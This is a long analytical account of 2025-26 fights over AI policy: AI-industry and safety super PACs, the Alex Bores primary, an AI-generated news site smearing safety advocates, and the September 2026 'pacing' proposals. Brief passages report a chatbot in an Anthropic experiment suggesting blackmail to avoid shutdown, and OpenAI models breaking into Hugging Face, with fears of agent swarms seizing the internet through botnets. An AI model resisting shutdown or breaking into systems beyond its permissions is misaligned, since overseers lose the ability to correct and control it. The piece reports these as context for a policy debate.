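Leading the Future, the super PAC Kovacevich had in mind, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its leaders are Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, and Zac Moffatt, who runs the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. According to Fortune (2025), they planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also contributed.

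Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. The group opposed the original bill but accepted the weaker version that became law. It says it favours regulation as long as Congress takes the lead. Vlasto accused Bores of wanting to hand oversight of AI to "Albany bureaucrats" to please his "doomer supporters".

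Think Big, Leading the Future's arm for Democratic races, spent $326,000 in January 2026 on the advertisement that caused the most trouble, which was about immigration. It had spent nearly $120,000 on an earlier attack in December. The January advertisement said that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and "powering their deportations" while he worked at Palantir. Manhattan Democrats strongly oppose Trump's deportations, so the charge could have done more damage there than anything about AI. Bores sent the group and the television stations a cease-and-desist letter that called the advertisement false and defamatory, City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reports, but Think Big kept running it.

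Bores worked at Palantir from November 2014 to March 2019, while it held a contract with ICE. He says he never worked on that contract, and his campaign says he turned down a request to add immigration to a Justice Department project he was working on. Vlasto offered no evidence to the contrary. Instead, he asked Bores to publish a full account of his work, which suggests the group did not know whether its advertisement was true.

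The timing of Bores's departure also weakens his account of it. He said in 2022 that he quit when Palantir decided to renew the ICE contract without the safeguards he had recommended, but City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) points out that he left five months before the renewal. His campaign says he expected the renewal. People inside and outside the company had been objecting to the contract for two years by the time he left, and a fair advertisement could have asked why he stayed so long. That question would have been awkward for Leading the Future, because Lonsdale, a Trump supporter, had helped found Palantir. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale's money had gone to the network's Republican arm, American Mission, not to Think Big.

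### The money behind Bores

Bores began the race as an underdog facing a $10 million threat, but by June his allies were spending far more than his opponents at Leading the Future. His main ally was Public First, a network run by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson to counter Leading the Future. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts Leading the Future's spending against Bores at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. Rogelberg's figure for all the safety-aligned super PACs is $19 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged about $3.5 million, which would explain most of the difference. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $21.3 million from the two networks together, which leaves about $13 million for Public First after subtracting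 Leading the Future's $8.1 million. By any of these counts, the groups supporting Bores outspent Leading the Future by more than 50%.

Vlasto said this proved that Anthropic had bought Bores. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, told Bores that he was in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Carson objected in an Associated Press article carried by Newsday, saying that he had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic contributed $20 million. If those figures are complete, Anthropic supplied about 40% of the money, which makes it more than a minor supporter of Public First but does not make the group a front for the company.

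According to Sledge, Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems to, because a group that gets millions for policy work can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

### Bores's defeat

Bores lost on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote. The race was the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*. Leading the Future had targeted Bores, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts his defeat among the group's first victories in a competitive election. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data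 centres. He told both AI companies on election night that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Carson had said before the vote that his side would win either way.

In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin is an interested party, and he leaves out the $13–19 million that Bores's allies spent. Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI, including the retiring congressman's support and $10 million from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg. The result alone does not show how many votes the advertisements moved.

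Kovacevich thinks both networks used the campaign mainly to signal to other politicians that Leading the Future would punish anyone who regulated AI without the industry's input, and that Public First would support anyone who tried. Larsen said he had got involved because of threats to "make examples of" candidates who wanted regulation. Such warnings did not stop Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah whom the White House pressed to drop an AI transparency bill. He won his race for the state Senate despite the industry's spending against him and said he would keep working on the issue. One legislator is not much evidence that the warnings fail, though, and election results would not show which politicians had decided against writing a bill.

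The industry's spending also had poor results in November. Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that either AI network backed in close races also lost. By then both networks were avoiding hard contests, and Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

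### OpenAI's distance from the super PAC

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published three weeks before the New York primary, denies that the company was behind Leading the Future. OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that it did not direct the group or have any insight into its operations, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity.

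There is little evidence against the statement about money. According to Obsolete, Nathan Leamer, who heads the group's advocacy arm, Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist, but OpenAI denied it. The claim of separation is less convincing. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, took part in early conversations about the super PAC and, by WIRED's account, helped set it up. He says he has no part in its daily decisions. Brockman told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, which suggests they were not purely personal. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely assume OpenAI wants whatever Leading the Future wants.

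OpenAI's leaders helped create Leading the Future and benefited from its work, but calling it "OpenAI's super PAC", as some critics do, is misleading.

OpenAI's employees objected more effectively than outsiders did. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon showed employees a preview of the June statement. About ten days after it appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become and had no plans to give more. Leading the Future had been expecting a second $25 million from him and his wife. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company for Brockman's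 decision. The employees' donations cannot have caused the decision, which he had already told staff about in June, but their earlier complaints may well have.

### An AI-written news site and anonymous accounts

In spring 2026 Calvin received an interview request from a reporter at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The request was slanted against his position and offered only a written exchange, so he forwarded it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who could find no such reporter. Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes running all 94 of the site's articles through an AI detector, which classified 69% as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the result was supported by the site's publicly visible code, which contained a button for generating a draft and instructions for an "AI interviewer".

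About 15% of the articles concerned AI, and some targeted named people. John Sherman, a broadcaster who campaigns on AI safety, had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks. Acutus put Sherman's income at risk as well as his reputation by naming the clients of his unrelated video business and saying it had asked each of them whether they planned to keep working with him.

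Johnston suspected that Leading the Future was paying for the site, but his evidence was indirect. The president of a Republican public relations firm had promoted Acutus articles, and that firm listed Moffatt's Targeted Victory as a client. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the connection "not a smoking gun", which was fair at the time. Leading the Future then said that a third-party vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract.

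That statement confirmed part of Johnston's suspicion, that someone working for the group had used the site, but did not establish that the group ordered the articles. Johnston judged that more than a third of the site's articles read like paid advocacy for interests including drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican Senate candidates. That suggests the site had several clients, which fits Leading the Future's explanation reasonably well. But the group pays its vendors to influence the debate and is responsible for checking how they do it.

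Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz later connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. "Doomers are dumb" mocked safety advocates, while "John Doomer" posed as one. Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says that Vlasto and Kwon were among the few people who amplified the accounts' material, some of which used pictures of people with Down syndrome to ridicule the industry's critics.

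The headline's claim that Leading the Future funded calls for violence goes further than the article's evidence, which ties the accounts to people connected with the super PAC. Johnston and the Tech Oversight Project are also parties to the dispute, as joint publishers of The OpenAI Files. Even so, a fake extremist account is worse than an ordinary insult, because readers may blame real campaigners for its posts.

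### Paid influencers

Build American AI also tried to pay influencers. A marketing agency offered them deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. The agency pitched the campaign to Lorenz, who covers influencers and politics, and she wrote about it in WIRED. An agency staff member told her the aim was to shift the debate subtly.

Safety groups have also paid for videos. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, and worked with creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, supported creators on condition that 60% of what they made during the programme dealt with AI's effects on society. Drew Spartz, who makes AI safety videos, told an audience there that one of his videos had initially performed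 poorly. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

Both sides paid for attention and used fear to get it. The groups behind the safety videos described their campaigns openly to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while the public learned of Build American AI's offers because Lorenz exposed them. But a sponsor's openness does not make the content accurate, and Spartz's title shows how the search for viewers can reward the most alarming detail in a research paper. ControlAI's money had evidently not bought Green's agreement, since he said he leaned towards thinking it was silly to believe that AI would kill everyone.

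### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) brought OpenAI's subpoenas to a wide audience on 15 October 2025. Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the reporter's pay. The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center, which is partly funded by FLI, one of the subpoenaed nonprofits. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article.

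OpenAI was right that NBC should have told readers from the start that a group in the story had helped pay the person who wrote it. But according to Tani, OpenAI objected to the funding, not the reporting, so its complaint gave no reason to doubt what the article said about the subpoenas. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, accused the company of trying to discredit the journalism instead of answering it. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani.

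People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the outlets' own editors supervised the fellows. Tani still thought editors should hesitate before accepting journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view, at a time when few people trust the press. His outlet, Semafor, had briefly taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. At about the time he began asking questions, the Washington Examiner published an article criticising the fellowship and pointing out that NBC had brought in its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. The article's timing made Tani suspicious, but he did not report that OpenAI had prompted it.

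The complaint was mild pressure compared with the subpoenas. Companies often ask for corrections and disclosures, and this request improved the article. Asking NBC to remove the story or the reporter would have been more troubling, but Tani does not suggest that OpenAI did so.

### Threats and violence against OpenAI

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a small protest group that had blocked the company's doors. WIRED reported the lockdown that day. Stop AI said the man had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. The group said it had expelled him, warned the police that he might be a danger to AI company employees, and disavowed his actions.

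The Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's home the following spring was far more serious. Lehane and others in the industry blamed the "incendiary rhetoric" of doomers. They had some basis for connecting the attack to the AI debate, because a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about how superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

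A reader who takes such a book literally might decide that almost anything is justified to stop the companies. Safety advocates who tell the public that everyone may die have a particular duty to rule out violence. Sherman's remark about burning data centres was careless, even as a prediction. But Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to stop the technology by international agreement, and they do not ask readers to attack the people who build it. Altman has also called superhuman AI a grave threat to humanity's existence, so holding that belief cannot by itself make a person responsible for someone else's crime.

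Acutus went further than Lehane and used the attack against PauseAI. PauseAI complains in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that the site portrayed advocates like its members as "anti-technology" extremists. No public evidence shows that PauseAI or any of the seven subpoenaed nonprofits encouraged or helped the attacker. Lehane could reasonably ask campaigners to watch their language, but blaming the movement for the attack was unjustified.

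## The September 2026 attack on effective altruism

After the attack on Altman's home in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed doomers' rhetoric. By mid-September, Altman himself was warning that humanity could lose control of the future to AI, and the Trump administration was attacking AI companies and safety campaigners as though they were one movement.

The companies had been moving in this direction since July, when their employees called for a slowdown in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Altman and other industry leaders said they supported "pacing" the growth of AI's capabilities, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

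### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, posted on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His job had been to make models more capable through pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data.

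Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop this kind of technology.

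Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. The 10% is a personal guess, and other researchers would give very different numbers. His statement that Anthropic has no plan yet is better evidence, because he leads the work that is supposed to produce one.

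Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with other laboratories. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) attributes this to Bloomberg.

### What Amodei and Altman proposed

Dario Amodei went further on Saturday 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies had to slow the rate at which they made their models more capable. He had seen little sense in a pause when FLI called for one in 2023, because he thought the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

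He had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

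His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

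Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. But evaluators can only check whether a company keeps its promises, and the limits on speed come in the second step, which no company could carry out alone. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Rivals responded quickly. Altman said OpenAI would adopt one of the proposals, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing".

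Altman published a fuller statement on the Sunday, which Kanchwala details in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He wanted to avoid both humanity losing control to AI and one person, company or country using AI to dominate everyone else. He said OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", a structured argument about risk, before any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error from rewards) that it expected to make a leading model much more capable. He also liked the idea of independent auditors. He accepted that pacing meant moving more slowly than OpenAI otherwise could, but he did not mean stopping.

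OpenAI was more tentative in its later guidelines. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Altman was therefore probably describing early versions of a practice that OpenAI was still developing.

### The administration's response

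Trump replied on Monday 14 September with a series of posts on Truth Social. He wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and ridiculed the idea that robots would march into cities and get rid of everyone (RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026)). He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", likened them to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

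That day Trump also called Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump also turned on AI leaders who were urging restraint, and asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. It was a reasonable question. A warning is usually more credible when the people giving it stand to lose money if the public believes it.

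The week before, David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had called the alarm a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming elections and to the growing threat that open-source AI, which anyone can download, posed to the companies' paid products. In his account, the companies were looking after their own interests.

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave a different answer. It posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to Scribner. Michael's explanation implies that the companies' leaders meant what they said, whereas Sacks's "psyop" implies that they did not. Officials and their allies used both explanations in the same week.

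Alongside these statements, Forlini quotes Pete Hegseth accusing effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric", but Hegseth had written this more than six months earlier. *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026) dates the post to 27 February, when the Pentagon was demanding the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and mocked its "defective altruism" in a passage reproduced in *Department of War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

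That dispute had been bitter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that the Pentagon's top research official, the post Michael holds, called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex". Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's tools, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a military supply-chain risk.

Hegseth had been using "effective altruism" as an insult for Anthropic since February, and the September slogan appeared within days of Amodei's essay, from an account in the name of the department's chief technology officer. That makes it hard to accept that the slogan was "seemingly unprompted", as *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) calls it.

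The campaign soon spread beyond the Pentagon. On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration's pro-AI memes were casting effective altruists as the enemy. In a memo, the White House accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", a reference to the money some effective altruists spend on the welfare of farmed shrimp.

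### One name for companies and nonprofits

The administration used "effective altruism" as a single name for people who had spent two years fighting each other. Shyam Sankar, a Palantir executive, made the most developed case for treating them as one group. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) argues that the movement's ideas and money are found in both the institutions that build AI and those that want to govern it. Sankar compared the movement's followers to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that believes it has a special right to direct everyone else.

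Part of this is true. The companies and nonprofits had shared donors and staff for years, and in September the companies and campaigners were giving the public a similar warning. An official who wanted to discredit that warning had little reason to distinguish between them.

The movement was also a convenient political opponent. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70% described themselves as left-leaning, most were white and male, and the average age was about 32. Attacking their views on shrimp or open borders was easier than rebutting Hubinger's views on superintelligence. The administration also had practical reasons to resist a slowdown, since it feared losing ground to China and damaging a stock market that AI companies had lifted.

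But the label fits the companies badly. Musk and Nadella both welcomed Amodei's proposal, and neither speaks for effective altruism. OpenAI had demanded the names of its critics' donors in 2025, and Sacks and Sankar were now making a similar argument about hidden money, with OpenAI among the targets. Even Sankar describes the movement's institutions as financing a "struggle over who controls the future", which suggests he knew they were not all on the same side.

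Conservative commentators also ignored the differences. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) called Amodei "the effective altruist" and complained that his colleagues at OpenAI, xAI and Google had joined him.

### How the companies and effective altruists responded

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have defended effective altruism. Amodei has distanced himself from the movement, although eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that people consider him a key figure in its early days. Distancing himself is harder because his sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, one of the movement's best-known advocates.

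Both companies nevertheless kept asking for a slower pace. On 21 September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI called for shared standards and common rules for reporting incidents, and argued that the United States should lead the effort. Two days later Altman told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

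On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence only hours later. Greg Brockman, whose money had helped launch the super PAC Leading the Future, signed OpenAI's call, *People must remain in control of the future*.

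The administration's campaign did not make the two companies withdraw. But a six-week delay is modest, and Anthropic chose its length. OpenAI said at the same time that it was "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

The effective altruist organisations treated the attack as a communication problem. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to honestly misinterpret them, and that it could explain them better. He also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health and development had received much more money than AI safety for many years. Coefficient Giving's grant record supports this point.

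Sjir Hoeijmakers runs Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. He thought it was good that effective altruism had no leader or spokesperson, even if this meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Having no leader also makes the movement easy to misrepresent, because no one has the authority to say what it wants from AI policy. Robinson's organisation supports effective altruism but does not direct it.

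Safety groups did not ally with the companies. According to Forlini, some people feared that the attacks would break up the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules. Safety groups therefore had their own reason to worry about the label, whatever they thought of Amodei.

### OpenAI and the groups it had subpoenaed

OpenAI's policies had moved towards those of the nonprofits it had subpoenaed. In August 2025 Lehane had asked Newsom for what amounted to an exemption from SB 53. A year later OpenAI was asking California for a stronger version of the law, and in September it wanted common incident reporting. Encode had campaigned for that kind of law while OpenAI was demanding Encode's emails about it.

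There is much less sign of a change in approach towards the groups themselves. OpenAI is not known to have apologised for the subpoenas, offered to pay the recipients' legal costs, or withdrawn Jason Kwon's suggestion that Musk might be behind his critics. Its counterclaims against Musk, the legal basis for the subpoenas, were unresolved when the two men praised the same essay. The companies also agreed on less than it seemed that weekend, because Musk was still trying to overturn his court defeat.

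The nonprofits kept watching OpenAI, and Not For Private Gain published its report on the company's promises that same month. OpenAI could adopt much of Encode's policy on incident reporting without either side trusting the other.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders agreed to slow AI development when they publicly supported a slowdown, and that such an agreement between competitors is illegal.

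American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers, but it allows each company to decide separately to slow down, and its chief executive to praise a rival's essay. The subscribers will therefore probably need more than the public statements to show that there was an agreement.

They may point to talks between the companies. 李's *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* cites a report by The Information that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a joint body to set industry standards. But companies can agree on how to test a model without agreeing on when to release it. Amodei's second step is closer to what the subscribers describe because it includes limits on the rate of progress. He presented it as something companies had yet to do, and said parts of it would require government help. That is some evidence that no such agreement existed when he wrote.

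Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety without breaking antitrust law. Altman said companies did not need to wait for one. Both positions are defensible, because Altman was talking mainly about work that each company could start alone, such as safety cases. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

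No ruling on the subscribers' claims was publicly known by early December. Until a judge decides whether the complaint is legally adequate, the suit shows only that someone was willing to make the allegation. It may still make the companies' lawyers more cautious about joint safety work.

### The evidence on public opinion

Forlini writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration started its campaign, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The poll suggests that the president, who had called this fear a hoax, had not persuaded most of the country, though it does not show that he made anyone more afraid.

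A single poll measures opinion at one time, so Politico could detect a change only if it had asked the same question in the same way before 14 September. Even a clear increase could have had other causes. In the week before Trump's posts, an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest, one of his senior colleagues had put the risk of extinction above 10%, and the heads of the two leading AI companies had called for a slower pace. Any of these could have alarmed people who never saw the phrase "Americanism, not effective altruism".

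Trump might also have reassured his own supporters while making his opponents more worried, and the national figure could hide both changes. In that case, his campaign would have worked on the people he most needed to keep. A better test would show the administration's messages to a random half of a sample and compare the two halves' answers.

Someone can tell a pollster that AI poses a "moderate" risk to humanity and still care more about losing a job, as the Seismic Foundation's findings suggest many people do.

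Robinson saw signs that the movement was growing, citing attendance at a conference in New York in mid-October. "We're on an up right now," he said. He has an interest in saying so, and new people may have come because of the companies' warnings as much as the administration's insults. Officials may also have cared less about the public than about Congress. The attack could have succeeded even as the polls moved the other way, if it made Republican legislators reluctant to support an AI bill that people would associate with effective altruism.

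### Bengio's call and later criticism

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, published the article *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* on 8 October, less than four weeks after Amodei's essay. His advice applied to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI.

Bengio's advice contradicts the reasoning of the many effective altruists who had joined the companies to make AI safer from the inside. Coxon's account supports his advice, since it describes people who understand the danger of AI but keep building it because they expect a rival to do so anyway. Joe Benton, who had left one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in September that many safety researchers he knew wanted to do the right thing but felt their companies were trapped in a race.

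Some evidence also favors staying at the companies. OpenAI's employees had complained about Leading the Future before Brockman decided to stop funding it, and outsiders had achieved much less. If the most cautious people leave, the companies will probably keep training models with fewer employees to object. Bengio's advice makes most sense if those people can do more good elsewhere, or if enough of them leave at once to slow the work down.

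Others doubted that the companies should set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and argued that people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. This objection does not depend on whether Amodei is sincere.

On 20 October METR, the nonprofit that Amodei had named as an example of an embedded evaluator, criticised Anthropic in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic, which had asked for outside scrutiny, had claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the company's risk report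 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The company's November proposals also got a mixed reception. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, went through Amodei's second essay principle by principle in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He was frustrated that Amodei again opened with AI's great potential and asserted, without really arguing for it, that things would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

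## Allies quarrelling or genuine opponents: the cases compared

A group of Anthropic's critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement* twelve days before the company announced that it would postpone training its next model. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win investors while racing to build AI that improves itself. The signatories include Max Tegmark of FLI and Nate Soares, who wants governments to stop such work by treaty. They also include Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the "effective accelerationism" movement (e/acc), and his fellow accelerationist George Hotz. Most explanations of the hostilities over AI safety would not predict that these people would sign the same statement.

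### Four explanations

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think doomers and accelerationists are fighting inside a single movement. Their acronym, TESCREAL, covers seven overlapping ideologies:

- transhumanism, which wants to enhance human beings through technology
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space
- singularitarianism, which expects machines to surpass human intelligence
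- rationalism, the community Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which makes the far future a central concern of ethics

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute DAIR, traces the pursuit of AGI through the TESCREAL ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. It argues that the people building AGI use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

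In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres calls the conflict between accelerationists and effective altruists a family dispute, and adds that such disputes "can be vicious". On a map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres would put the two camps about an inch apart, and both three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as bias and disinformation. Torres accepts that the two camps disagree about the risk of extinction and about regulation. Their ultimate goals also differ a little, because Verdon wants civilisation to use as much energy as possible, while longtermists want to maximise moral value. But both hope for superintelligence and a civilisation spread across many galaxies, and neither insists that its inhabitants be biological.

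If Torres is right, the two camps should disagree mostly about danger and timing. They should make peace, as what Torres calls "lovers holding hands", if they ever agree about the danger.

Critics of the TESCREAL thesis reply that people can share origins and assumptions without sharing aims. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen both assume that AI will shape the future and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars, but argues that Republicans and Democrats would also look similar to a medieval peasant, since both believe citizens should choose their leaders by voting. Brennan's main complaint is that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people having it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard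 of any of these ideologies. On this view, the camps could share a vocabulary and still want incompatible laws.

Brennan belongs to the community that Torres criticises, and Torres used to belong to it, so neither is a neutral judge. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar called the thesis "highly polemical" and said it leaves out much of the history of AI. Torres answered that whether it is polemical is in the eye of the beholder.

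David Sacks puts Anthropic and the safety nonprofits on one side and the rest of the industry on the other. He says the first group shares an interest in frightening the public and regulating its rivals. If he is right, we should expect the nonprofits to go easy on Anthropic and the other companies to oppose them both.

A fourth explanation is that companies are defending themselves. In Jason Kwon's friendly version, OpenAI issued the subpoenas in response to a lawsuit from a competitor. Michael Page gave a hostile version in a post that thezvi reprints, calling the subpoenas "an effective tax on criticism". Neither man thought OpenAI was acting on a theory about extinction. If this explanation is right, a company would go after anyone who threatens its money or legal position, whatever they believe about AI, and would stop when it loses more than it gains.

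### Five tests

How angry the two sides are will not help much in choosing between these explanations. The following questions are more useful:

1. Was the dispute about wording, or about the law or the control of a company?
2. What costs did one side impose on the other?
3. Did either side give way when challenged?
4. Did the two sides, or people within them, keep cooperating?
5. Who directed the hostility: a company, its investors, its lawyers, a government or the campaigners?

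| Episode | What was at stake | Cost imposed | Who gave way | Cooperation alongside | Who directed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
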